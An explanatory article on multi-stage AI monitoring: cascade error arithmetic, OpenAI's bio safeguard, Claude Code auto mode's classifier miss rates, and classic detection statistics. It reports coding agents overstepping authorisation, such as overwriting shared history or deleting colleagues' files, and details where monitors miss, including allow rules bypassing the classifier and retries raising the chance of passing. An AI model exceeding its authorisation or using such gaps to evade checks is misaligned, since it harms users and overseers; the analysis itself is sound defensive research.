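# Cascaded and joint judgment in multi-stage AI monitoring

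## What do cascaded and joint judgment mean in AI monitoring?

AI monitoring means checking an AI system's inputs, outputs and actions to catch harm while people are using the system. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, watch mainly for misuse, where a user tries to get dangerous help from the model, and misalignment, where the model acts against the intentions of the people it works for. A monitor judges an item, which can be a message, an exchange, an action or a whole session, and the company then blocks the item or lets it through. The monitor can be a written rule, a small classifier, a language model or a person.

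Running a careful monitor on every item is slow and expensive, so the usual approach is a cascade, a chain of monitors in which each stage after the first checks only the items flagged by the stage before it. Joint judgment is a looser term for considering several pieces of evidence, or several monitors' outputs, together before deciding. A system can use both, depending on which of three meanings "joint" has.

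### One item in a three-stage stack

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help growing a dangerous pathogen, phrasing the request like a coursework question, and the chatbot answers. The company would want to block this exchange. The first stage of its monitoring system is a filter, a model that needs little compute and gives every item a score between 0 and 1. The filter flags anything that scores at or above the company's chosen threshold of 0.2 and clears the rest. The exchange scores 0.3, so it moves on to a slower and stronger classifier, which has its own threshold and also flags it. A human reviewer then reads the exchange, recognises the request as dangerous, and blocks it.

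Any of the three stages could have let the exchange through. With slightly blander wording, the filter might have scored it only 0.1, and the answer would have reached the user without the classifier or the reviewer seeing it. The classifier could have taken the coursework framing at face value, and so could a reviewer who was in a hurry or knew little biology. Blocking the exchange required all three stages to judge it correctly, because once one stage clears an exchange, no later stage can correct the mistake.

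Some chains are longer. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers the company uses to monitor its own models internally: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and, at the end, a human response. A probe is a small classifier that reads the monitored model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing its output, instead of its text.

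Two error rates describe how well any monitor does:

- The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful items that the monitor lets through.
- The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless items that it flags.

Lowering the threshold makes the monitor flag more items, both harmful and harmless, so misses fall and false alarms rise. A miss rate alone therefore means little, since a monitor that flags every item has a miss rate of zero.

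SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk, ran a test that lets us calculate both rates for two OpenAI models with their safeguards on. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for that model, reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. Its miss rate was therefore 17.1% and its false-alarm rate 4.7%. The older GPT-5.6 Sol missed more, 33.8%, but wrongly refused only 1% of benign requests. Because the newer model also raised more false alarms, we can't tell from these figures alone how much of its lower miss rate came from better judgment and how much from a stricter boundary. Some misses are also more serious than others. SecureBio noted that the answers GPT-5.6 Sol did give varied a good deal in risk.

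In a chain, the escalation rate is the share of items that one stage passes to the next for closer checking. A stage's conditional miss rate is the share of harmful items reaching it that it clears. The end-to-end miss rate is the share of all harmful items that the whole system lets through. A reviewer at the end of a chain can have a low conditional miss rate even when the end-to-end miss rate is high, because the reviewer's rate excludes the harmful items that earlier stages cleared.

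### Why most flags are false alarms

The base rate is the share of items that are harmful, and it is presumably very low on a general-purpose chatbot. The table shows the results of running a filter on a million items, of which one in a thousand is harmful. The filter has respectable error rates, missing 10% of harmful items and flagging 1% of harmless ones. The numbers are invented for illustration.

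| | Harmful | Harmless | All items |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Cleared | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The filter catches nine harmful items in ten, and yet about eleven of every twelve flags are false alarms. Its 1% error applies to almost a million harmless items, its 90% success to only a thousand harmful ones. With b for the base rate, m for the miss rate and f for the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

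b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f].

In this example, 8.3% of the filter's flags are correct. If one item in ten were harmful, 91% of its flags would be correct at the same threshold. For half its flags to be correct at the original base rate, the filter would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%, roughly one-eleventh of its current rate.

This is why test-set figures do not carry over directly to live traffic. To test its misuse monitors, OpenAI assembled borderline or plausibly high-risk conversations from real use, cases from its investigations team that it wants the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour not yet seen in production. Such a set is useful for finding harmful conversations that the monitors miss, but harm is far more common in it than in ordinary traffic, so the share of flags that are correct would be much higher on the test set than in live use.

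The table also shows why a cascade is useful. Blocking all 10,890 flagged items would mean refusing 9,990 harmless users, and having people read them all would be costly. A second stage that reads only the flagged items handles about 1% of the traffic, and 8.3% of what it reads is harmful, compared with 0.1% of what the filter reads. If the second stage clears 98% of the harmless items it receives and has a conditional miss rate of 10%, it passes on 810 harmful items and about 200 harmless ones, so about four in five of the items that reach the human reviewer are harmful. It also misses 90 harmful items, in addition to the 100 the filter missed.

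In practice, staff usually learn the truth only about items that a monitor flagged. This is called selective verification. It lets them fill in the top row of the table but not the second row, which contains the misses.

### Two rules for blocking

A company with two or more monitors needs a rule for turning their verdicts into an action. The first rule is to block an item only if every stage flags it. A cascade that ends in a block follows this rule, because an item reaches the last stage only if every earlier stage has flagged it. Running all the monitors on every item and blocking only the items that all of them flag would give the same outcome, provided that no monitor's verdict depends on the earlier ones. The cascade avoids running later monitors on items that an earlier stage didn't flag.

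The second rule is to block an item if any stage flags it. Each monitor then has to check everything the others let through, so the saving disappears for harmless items, which make up most of the traffic.

Requiring every stage to flag an item before blocking it reduces false alarms, because a harmless item is blocked only when all the monitors are wrong about it. It can increase misses but not reduce them, because any one monitor can release a harmful item. Blocking an item when any monitor flags it has the opposite effects. Suppose two monitors with the error rates of the filter above check the same million items. Each alone misses 100 harmful items and raises 9,990 false alarms. If both must flag an item to block it, the pair misses between 100 harmful items (when they miss the same ones) and 200 (when they miss entirely different ones), and raises at most 9,990 false alarms. If one flag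 is enough, the pair misses at most 100 harmful items and perhaps none, and raises between 9,990 and 19,980 false alarms.

Where a pair of monitors falls within those ranges depends on how often both are wrong on the same items. If their errors are independent, requiring both flags gives 190 misses and about 100 false alarms, while accepting either flag gives 10 misses and about 19,880 false alarms. The co-failure rate, the share of items on which every monitor is wrong, is a useful measure of this overlap. OpenAI trains its models to refuse biological misuse separately from its classifiers, and says this is meant to make the safeguards' failures less correlated.

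SecureBio's later testing provides an example of the second rule. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a benchmark that measures whether an AI agent will help someone get around the safety screening of DNA orders. An early variant of the model, with the separate biological classifiers switched off, refused only 2.1% of these requests. Variants with the full production safeguards refused all of them, because the classifiers blocked what the model would have answered. The benchmark does not measure the false alarms that the extra layer adds. SecureBio also warned against relying on the classifiers alone, since attackers may get past them and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted users. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without the classifiers.

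### OpenAI's two-tier safeguard

Real systems often mix the two rules, as OpenAI's safeguard for biology and chemistry does. It is a cascade of two automated tiers, and the company uses the same design for cybersecurity. The account below follows the GPT-6 Astra card of September 2026, but the safeguard remains relevant to newer models. In its November card, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI rates both of those models High for biological and chemical capability and describes their safeguards as its strongest yet.

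In the first tier, fast classifiers scan the messages in every conversation to check whether the content relates to biology or chemistry. Some read the model's activations, and others are updated versions of the topical classifiers that OpenAI used with earlier models. If any classifier flags the content, it goes to the second tier.

OpenAI calls that tier a safety reasoner, a language model trained to reason about a safety policy before it gives a verdict. It identifies which category of a written threat taxonomy, if any, the monitored model's response belongs to, and blocks responses in the high-risk categories.

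The any-flag rule applies within the first tier, where it reduces misses, and the every-stage rule applies between the tiers, where it reduces false alarms. If the first tier is judged as a detector of harm, its false-alarm rate must be very high, since it also flags harmless writing about biology, such as a student's exam revision. These false alarms do little damage because a flag there leads only to a closer look. A miss is more serious because the item gets no closer look, and OpenAI evidently chose the classifiers to limit misses. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, which announced a public version of the reasoner, describes the classifiers in front of it as small, fast and "high-recall". Recall is the share of harmful or relevant items that a monitor catches, or one minus its miss rate.

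The reasoner could in principle read everything, but OpenAI notes in *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the technical report on the public version, that it can take a lot of time and computing power. The report also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform the reasoning model when it works directly from the policy. This complicates the usual picture of a weak filter followed by a strong judge. The second tier is more flexible and can follow a detailed policy, but it is not necessarily more accurate than the first on every kind of content.

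For higher-risk uses, activation classifiers also run while the model is writing. When they detect signs of harmful content, the system pauses delivery to the user while a separate check runs. If the check confirms the harm, the system blocks the response. Otherwise, the text resumes. Accounts that cross a set level of risk may go to deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to manual review. Human reviewers therefore look mainly at patterns in an account's behaviour, often after the individual responses have been blocked or delivered.

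### Three meanings of "joint"

Joint evidence means that one monitor sees the connected parts of a record together, such as a request with its reply. The standard case is an exchange classifier, which judges a model's reply together with the conversation that produced it. OpenAI's misalignment monitor reads the model's written reasoning as well as its actions and the conversation's inputs and outputs. For its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI reported that automated systems also look across conversations for unsafe patterns that would not be clear from any single moment. The term "joint evidence" describes what a monitor reads and does not specify how many monitors there are or who decides.

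Joint scoring means combining the scores of several monitors before making any decision. If two monitors each flag at 0.5 and an item scores 0.45 with one and 0.40 with the other, neither flags it, so both of the blocking rules above let it through. A system that averages the scores and flags at 0.4 would catch it, because the average is 0.425. Averaging can also miss items that the any-flag rule catches, such as one with scores of 0.05 and 0.55, which average only 0.30. A fair comparison has to hold the false-alarm rate fixed, because otherwise the apparent benefit of combining scores may come only from a lower threshold.

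A joint model makes several related judgments at once, whereas a pipeline uses a separate model for each. For example, one joint model might judge what an exchange is about, whether the reply gives real help, and how bad the result could be. OpenAI's safeguard is a pipeline in this respect, because one set of models judges the topic and another judges the harm. However, the reasoner in the second tier jointly judges whether a response is dangerous and what kind of danger it poses.

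None of the three rules out a cascade. The January 2026 edition of *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, compares two cascades, from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in which probes check the traffic first and escalate suspicious items to a language model. Anthropic's system, Constitutional Classifiers++, uses joint evidence because it judges the input and output together, while Google DeepMind's monitors only inputs. A cascade can also use joint scoring if the second stage adds the first stage's score to its own instead of discarding it.

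It matters which stage reads the request and reply together. If the filter reads only the request and the second stage reads the whole exchange, the filter can clear a harmless-looking request that draws a harmful reply, and the monitor that could detect the problem never receives it. Adding the two stages' scores would not help either, because the second stage never scored that exchange.

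## How do misses build up along a chain of monitors?

A cascade blocks only what every stage flags, so a harmful item missed at any stage gets through. The chain's end-to-end catch rate, the share of all harmful items that it blocks, is therefore the product of each stage's catch rate on the harmful items it receives. In the earlier example of a million items, the filter and the second stage each caught 90% of the harmful items they received, so together they caught 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, or 810 of the 1,000 harmful items.

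If m₁, m₂, … mₖ are the conditional miss rates of k stages, the end-to-end miss rate M is

M = 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) … (1 − mₖ).

This holds for any cascade, whether or not the stages tend to miss the same items, because each conditional rate counts only the harmful items that reached that stage. The rates are hard to measure because a test of the second stage has to use harmful items that the first stage flagged, not a general collection of harmful items.

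A catch rate cannot exceed 100%, so adding a stage never raises the product of the catch rates. The chain therefore cannot catch more than its first stage catches alone. If the filter misses 10% of harmful items, that 10% will get through even with a perfect second stage and a perfect reviewer. Adding even a good reviewer, who recognises 95% of the harmful items that arrive, lowers the number blocked in the example from 810 to about 770.

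The second-stage reviewer is there to release the filter's false alarms. False-alarm rates multiply just as catch rates do, because the cascade blocks a harmless item only if every stage wrongly flags it. Each stage's rate is measured on the harmless items that reach it. The filter flags 1% of harmless items and the reviewer flags 2% of those, so the cascade blocks 0.02%, or about 200 out of 999,000. Multiplying lowers the false-alarm rate far more than the catch rate, because false-alarm rates are close to zero and catch rates are close to one. Here the reviewer releases 98% of the false alarms, along with a tenth of the harmful items the filter caught.

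### The Viola–Jones face detector

A well-known use of this arithmetic comes from computer vision. *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) describes a program that finds faces in a photograph by checking small squares of the image at many positions and sizes. Hardly any of the squares contain a face. One test set had 507 faces in 75 million squares, a base rate of about seven in a million.

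Viola and Jones's face detector is a cascade of 38 classifiers. The first computes only two features, each a difference in brightness between neighbouring rectangles. One of them compares the eyes with the cheeks, which are often lighter. Viola and Jones lowered this classifier's threshold until it found every face in a validation set, and accepted that it would also pass 40% of the image squares without a face. Later classifiers compute more features, and if any of them rejects a square, the detector never checks it again. The full cascade has more than 6,000 features but computed only ten per square on average.

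In *Robust Real-Time Face Detection*, Viola and Jones (2004) used both products to set targets for each stage. For ten stages to find 90% of faces, each stage has to pass 99% of the faces that reach it, because 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. The false-alarm rate at each stage can be much higher than the rate for the whole chain. If each stage passes 30% of the non-faces it receives, the chain passes 0.30¹⁰, or about six in a million. Even that rate matters when faces are so rare. On the set of 75 million squares, a detector with exactly these rates would find about 460 faces and raise about 440 false alarms.

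A good early stage therefore has very few misses and many false alarms. Ordinary training methods instead aim for few errors overall. Viola and Jones, in *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, changed their training method so that a missed face counted for more than a false alarm at every step. Compared with ordinary training, this halved false alarms in a full cascade that found 91% of faces.

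Later stages also have a harder task. The non-faces that reach them are those that earlier classifiers failed to reject, so at the same catch rate a later classifier raises more false alarms than an early one. The same is likely in AI monitoring, where a classifier that clears 98% of ordinary harmless conversations may clear far fewer of the harmless conversations that a filter has flagged, because those look suspicious.

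### Working from stand-alone miss rates

Developers may test each monitor separately on the same collection of harmful items. This gives stand-alone miss rates a₁, a₂, … aₖ, which count all harmful items and not only those that would reach the stage. They don't determine the end-to-end miss rate, but they do limit it:

max(a₁, …, aₖ) ≤ M ≤ min(1, a₁ + … + aₖ).

As with the pair of monitors earlier, M is lowest when the misses overlap as much as possible and highest when they don't overlap at all. For three monitors that each miss 10% of harmful items, M is between 10% and 30%, and would be 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% if their misses were independent.

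If the monitors' errors are independent, a cascade's miss rate is therefore close to its maximum, although independence helps when a single flag is enough to block. The calculation doesn't establish how much real monitors' errors overlap. A developer who assumes independence won't underestimate the misses by much when the individual miss rates are low, since the maximum here is only three percentage points above the rate under independence.

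Assuming independence is riskier for false alarms. If one monitor has a stand-alone false-alarm rate of 1% and another 2%, the cascade's rate can be anything from zero to 1%. If their false alarms are independent, the rate is 0.02%, and the worst case is fifty times that. In the worst case, the million items would produce 9,990 false alarms instead of about 200, because the second stage would clear none of the first stage's false alarms.

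Both sets of limits assume that a monitor gives the same verdict on an item whether or not an earlier stage has flagged it. A human reviewer who knows that two classifiers have already flagged a conversation may judge it differently because of those flags.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic has published error rates for each stage of a widely used cascade. Its coding agent, Claude Code, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. In manual mode, it asks for permission before most of these actions, and users approved 93% of the requests. In auto mode, a chain of rules and classifiers handles these approvals. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team subscriptions in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

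Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the chain, which starts with allow rules. These clear tools that can't change anything, such as file search, and actions the user has chosen to always allow. Auto mode suspends any user rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run. The allow rules also clear edits to files inside the project folder, on the grounds that the user can review those later through version control.

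Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a two-stage classifier. The first stage is a fast filter in which a language model, instructed to err on the side of blocking, gives a one-word verdict without reasoning. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons about the same material before deciding. The classifier blocks an action only if both stages flag it. The agent then gets the reason and usually tries another way, so a false alarm typically leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code escalates to the user.

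Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on a separate set of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The last row of the table is calculated from the two rows above it.

| | False alarms, real traffic | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, synthetic leaks |
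|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and reasoning stage together | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Reasoning stage, among items it receives | 4.7% | 11% | 4.0% |

For the overeager actions, the filter catches 93.4% and the whole chain catches 83%. The reasoning stage therefore catches 0.83/0.934, or about 89%, of the dangerous actions that reach it, so its conditional miss rate is about 11%. The same calculation for the synthetic leaks, 1 − 0.943/0.982, gives 4%.

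The slower, more careful reasoning stage accounts for most of the misses. Together, the two stages let through 17% of overeager actions, with 6.6 percentage points from the filter and 10.4 from the reasoning stage. This is because Anthropic told the filter to flag anything doubtful and left the reasoning stage to release the false alarms. The reasoning stage releases about 95% of the harmless actions it receives, but it also releases some dangerous ones.

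Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the base rate of dangerous actions. If one action in a thousand were dangerous and the error rates were those for overeager actions, only about 1% of the filter's blocks would be correct when it was used alone. It would interrupt the agent on roughly one action in twelve, and an agent that takes hundreds of actions in a session could hardly work that way. With both stages, about 17% of blocks would be correct.

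The 11% is a rough figure. Three misses out of 52 would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%, so the filter's 6.6% can't be a count from a single run. Anthropic doesn't explain the number, but it could be an average over repeated runs. If the whole chain missed nine of the 52 actions and the filter accounted for three or four of them, the reasoning stage cleared six of 49 or five of 48, which is 12% or 10%. A difference of one action therefore changes the rate by about two percentage points, and sampling error adds more uncertainty. The figure for synthetic leaks is based on more cases, with 39 misses among the 982 attempts that the filter forwarded.

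The 52 actions also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it. The set therefore omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent might try to overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier would detect the overwriting but treat the request as permission for it. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions to fix this but found no version that did more good than harm. Since both stages see the same material, the fault lies in how the classifier weighs the user's words, and extra reasoning gives it more opportunity to rationalise the action.

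These figures describe an early version that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic later strengthened the classifier against attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, and its overall miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were synthetic and deliberately malicious, so the 7% can't be compared with the 17% for overeager actions. Anthropic did not break the 7% down by stage.

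### Actions that never reach the classifier

The miss rates in the table count only the dangerous actions that the classifier lets through. If an allow rule clears a dangerous action, the classifier never receives it, so the allow rules act as an extra stage at the front of the chain. If they clear a share s of dangerous actions, the total miss rate for overeager actions is s + (1 − s) × 17%. If s were 10%, for example, the total would be about 25%.

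Anthropic gives no figure for s, but an outside test shows how large it can get. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 deliberately vague requests to tidy up branches, jobs, services and stored files. They counted an action as unsafe if it touched anything outside an authorised list. The agent attempted 142 unsafe actions:

- Allow rules cleared 51 of them, all edits to files inside the project folder.
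- The classifier received the other 91 and cleared 64.
- The classifier blocked the remaining 27.

The classifier's conditional miss rate was 64/91, or 70.3%, and the end-to-end miss rate was 115/142, or 81.0%. Even with a perfect classifier, the chain would have missed 36%, because 51 of the 142 actions never reached the classifier. The allow rules also reduced false alarms. The classifier blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it received (31.9%), or 19.8% of the 111 safe actions the agent attempted.

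Nearly all the unsafe edits came from one kind of task, cleaning up stored files, so s would have been very different with a different mix of tasks. Ji and colleagues also warn against comparing their miss rates with Anthropic's 17%. Their requests put authorised and forbidden targets side by side and left the boundary vague, whereas Anthropic's overeager actions came from ordinary work.

It's also debatable how many of these misses a better classifier could have avoided. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of three coding agents, including Claude Code. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions they recorded, 132 broke only rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the agent's tool outputs. For instance, an agent might delete a colleague's files when nobody had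 told it to delete only the user's.

Yang and colleagues then added a statement of what the user permitted and had Claude Code's classifier judge the same actions again. Its miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and the share of authorised actions it blocked fell from 42% to 2%. Both fell because the classifier had information it had lacked before, whereas changing its threshold would normally reduce one kind of error and increase the other. However, the statements came from the benchmark's answer key, and real users will rarely be so precise. The miss rates are also shares of only 24 actions, and the results varied between runs. Three rounds of decisions on those actions under the original requests gave 13, 10 and 16 misses.

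In another test, they sent the recorded checks to a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, which refused all 197 requests that reached the reasoning stage. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, so the chain blocked everything its fast filter flagged. Misses fell from 10 of the 24 out-of-scope actions to one, but wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 authorised actions.

### When any error is a miss

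A similar formula appears in work on language models that grade other models' output. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, reviewed 49 studies of such judges in medicine and found none that measured how errors build up when several judges work in sequence. They offered a projection instead. If each of k judges makes an error with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them errs is

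1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For three judges that are each wrong 15% of the time, this comes to 39%. Li and colleagues present the figure as an illustration of the risk under plausible assumptions, not as a measured rate.

The expression is the cascade formula with the same miss rate at every stage. It gives the end-to-end miss rate of a cascade that blocks only what every stage flags, where p is the fraction of harmful items reaching a stage that the stage misses. If three stages each miss 15% of the harmful items they receive, the cascade lets 39% through. The stages' errors don't have to be independent, because p is already conditional on an item reaching the stage.

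The formula doesn't work if p is a general error rate that mixes misses with false alarms. When a filter wrongly flags a harmless item, a later stage can still release it before the error reaches the user. The blocking rule also matters. The table assumes three monitors with independent errors, each of which misses 15% of harmful items and flags 15% of harmless ones.

| Rule | Harmful items missed | Harmless items blocked |
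|---|---:|---:|
| Block only if all three flag | 39% | 0.3% |
| Block if any one flags | 0.3% | 39% |

In the medical example behind the projection, three judges assess the factual accuracy, medication safety and clarity of a hospital discharge summary. This is not a monitoring cascade, because no judge decides what the next one sees. The 39% is the chance that at least one of the three verdicts is wrong, whether through an unfair criticism or an overlooked mistake. Li and colleagues chose the 15% to fit published scores for agreement between judges and experts, so neither figure is a miss rate.

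They write that correlation between judges' errors raises the compound error, but with their chosen correlation of 0.6, their adjustment formula as printed lowers it from 39% to 19%. The compound error should fall if each judge's own error rate stays the same, because errors that coincide affect fewer summaries.

The "at least one" formula is useful for a different monitoring problem, in which an agent keeps trying. If each dangerous attempt has a 17% chance of getting past auto mode and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. The exponent here is the number of attempts, and the 17% already includes the misses of both classifier stages.

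Li and colleagues recommend using no more than three judges in sequence. That is sensible at an error rate of 15%, but the number of stages matters less than how much each one misses. The face detector of Viola and Jones had 38 stages and still found more than 90% of faces, so each stage missed, on average, less than 0.3% of the faces that reached it. A three-stage monitor could miss about 3.5% at each stage and still catch 90% overall.

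## Why can judging all the evidence together catch more?

An ordinary cascade accumulates misses from stage to stage, and it also loses information. Each stage reduces a detailed score to "flag" or "clear". The next stage usually doesn't receive the score, so it can't distinguish a near-certain flag from a marginal one.

### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved which rule misses the fewest harmful items at a given false-alarm rate. Let x stand for all the evidence about an item, such as the scores of several monitors. Let p₁(x) be the probability of seeing that evidence if the item is harmful and p₀(x) the probability if it is harmless (for continuous scores, these are probability densities). The likelihood ratio is

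L(x) = p₁(x) / p₀(x).

A ratio of 20 means that the evidence is twenty times as likely to come from a harmful item as from a harmless one. If α is the highest false-alarm rate the company will accept, the best rule is to flag an item when

L(x) > t, where t satisfies P(L(x) > t | harmless) = α.

No other rule with a false-alarm rate of α or less has a lower miss rate. If many items tie at t, the rule may have to flag a random share of them to reach α.

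The proof works by swapping items. Suppose a rule flags some items with a ratio of 3 and clears others with a ratio of 16. Take a group of each kind, each containing 0.1% of all harmless items. Clearing the first group and flagging the second leaves the false-alarm rate unchanged. But the first group contains 0.3% of all harmful items and the second contains 1.6%, so the swap lowers the miss rate by 1.3 percentage points. When no such swap remains, the rule is a threshold on L.

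The odds that an item is harmful are L(x) × b/(1 − b), so ranking items by the ratio L(x) also ranks them by how likely they are to be harmful, whatever the base rate b is.

More evidence therefore can never make the best possible rule worse, because the rule need not use it. A rule that uses only part of x, or a yes/no summary of it, is one of the rules the lemma covers, so it can at best match the threshold on L. This is the theoretical case for both joint evidence and joint scoring.

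### Two scores and a 1% limit

Suppose two monitors score every item. Harmless items get scores from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Harmful items get scores with the same spread but a mean of 2. The scores are conditionally independent, which means that within each group, one monitor's score doesn't help predict the other's. The company accepts false alarms on 1% of harmless items.

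The log-likelihood ratio for one score is ln L = 2x − 2. Likelihood ratios multiply when the evidence is independent, so their logarithms add. Blum's *Sensor Networking for Detection* gives this sum as the best test for any number of independent sensors. For two scores, the sum is 2(x₁ + x₂) − 4, so the best rule is to add the scores and flag a high total.

| Rule | Threshold | Harmful items missed |
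|---|---:|---:|
| Use one score only | 2.33 | 63% |
| Block if either monitor flags | 2.57 for each | 51% |
| Block if both monitors flag | 1.28 for each | 42% |
| Block if the sum is high | 3.29 for the sum | 31% |

If both monitors have to flag an item, each can have a false-alarm rate of 10% and the combined rate will be 1%, because 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Each then catches 76% of harmful items, and together they catch 0.76², or 58%. If one flag is enough, each monitor can have a false-alarm rate of only about 0.5% for the same combined rate, so both have to use a high threshold.

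The sum does better because its distributions for harmless and harmful items overlap less. Its mean is 0 for harmless items and 4 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of √2 for both. The means are therefore 2.83 standard deviations apart, compared with 2 for a single score.

Two items show where the 11-point gap between the last two rules comes from. The first scores 2.2 and 1.2 on the two monitors, and the second scores 1.3 on both. If both monitors must flag an item, the company blocks the second item but clears the first, because one of its scores falls just short of the threshold. But the first item has a likelihood ratio of about 16, and the second only about 3. If the company adds the scores instead, it blocks the first item and clears the second.

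### A cascade that keeps the first score

A cascade can get most of the benefit of adding the scores without running both monitors on every item. Suppose the first monitor is a filter that escalates every item scoring above 0.52. It escalates 30% of harmless items and 93% of harmful ones, so its flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.93/0.30, or 3.1.

That single number replaces very different scores. A score of 0.53 has a likelihood ratio of 0.39, so it is evidence that the item is harmless. A score of 3.5 has a ratio of about 150. Every item that reaches the second stage has the same verdict from the filter, so if the filter passes on nothing else, only the second stage's own score can distinguish these two items.

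Alternatively, the first stage can pass on its score as well, and the second stage can apply its threshold to the sum of the two scores. The table compares the two designs, with the second threshold always set to give 1% false alarms overall.

| Harmless items escalated | Harmful items the filter clears | Total missed, second score only | Total missed, both scores added |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 23.6% | 41.7% | 35.5% |
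| 30% | 7.0% | 47.4% | 31.3% |
| 100% | 0% | 62.8% | 30.8% |

With 30% escalation, checking in sequence costs almost nothing. The cascade misses 31.3% of harmful items when it keeps the first score, against 30.8% when both monitors score everything. Discarding the score raises the misses by another 16 percentage points. (A company that kept the joint threshold of 3.29 instead of lowering it slightly would miss 31.7%, with false alarms at 0.97%.)

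The filter clears 7% of harmful items, but total misses rise by only half a percentage point. The joint rule would also have missed about seven in eight of those items, because an item with a first score below 0.52 needs a second score above about 2.8 to reach the joint threshold, and few harmful items score that high.

If the second stage doesn't use the first score, a filter that escalates more items makes the cascade worse. The second stage receives more harmless items, so it needs a lower false-alarm rate to stay within the overall limit. It can flag 10% of the harmless items it receives when the filter escalates 10%, but only 3.3% when the filter escalates 30%.

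A stricter filter causes more misses by clearing items too soon. At 10% escalation, the cascade that discards the filter's score misses 10.9 points more than the joint rule. About 4.7 of those points come from items cleared too soon and 6.2 from the discarded score. Sequence therefore matters little only if the filter escalates nearly every item that could plausibly reach a high total.

The example also assumes that each monitor detects things the other doesn't. In practice, the second stage often reads the same text as the filter, and if it extracted everything useful from that text, the filter's score would add nothing. If the two scores were identical, their sum would miss 63%, the same as one score alone. If they had a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the sum would miss 51%. The filter's score is useful to the extent that the filter detects signs the stronger monitor misses. At least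 one deployed system combines its stages' scores.

### Wald's sequential test

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced the sequential probability ratio test, a staged procedure that keeps the evidence from earlier stages. It collects observations one at a time and updates a running likelihood ratio. The test stops with the verdict "harmful" if the ratio rises to an upper threshold, or "harmless" if it falls to a lower one. Otherwise, it takes another observation.

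For a false-alarm rate of α and a miss rate of β, the thresholds are approximately

(1 − β)/α for flagging and β/(1 − α) for clearing.

With both error rates at 1%, these are 99 and 1/99, or about +4.6 and −4.6 on a logarithmic scale. In the example, each normally distributed score x adds 2x − 2 to the logarithm. Suppose an item could have as many scores as the test needs. Scores of 1.8, 2.1 and 1.5 would bring the total to 1.6, then 3.8, then 4.8, and the test would flag the item after the third. None of the three scores reaches 2.33, the threshold for a single score at a 1% false-alarm rate.

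In *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test, whether the item is harmful or harmless.

Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, calculated how much the test saves compared with one that fixes the number of observations in advance. They modelled the evidence as a continuous, noisy stream that drifts upwards under one hypothesis and downwards under the other. When both error rates have the same limit α, the amounts of evidence needed are

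- (Φ⁻¹(α))² for the fixed test, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function
- ½(1 − 2α) ln[(1 − α)/α] on average for Wald's test.

At α = 1% these come to 5.41 and 2.25, a 58% reduction. The reduction grows from 36% toward a maximum of 75% as the error limit gets stricter, but it approaches that maximum very slowly, and a 70% reduction requires an error rate of about two in ten million.

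With unequal error limits, the saving can shrink almost to nothing on whichever hypothesis takes longer to settle, which is where Doerks and colleagues measure it. In monitoring, however, the overall saving depends mostly on harmless items. If the false-alarm limit is 0.1% and the miss limit is 10%, their formulas give a saving of 38% on harmful items and 76% on harmless ones. The fairly loose miss limit lets the test clear an item quickly, while the strict false-alarm limit means that flagging one takes more evidence.

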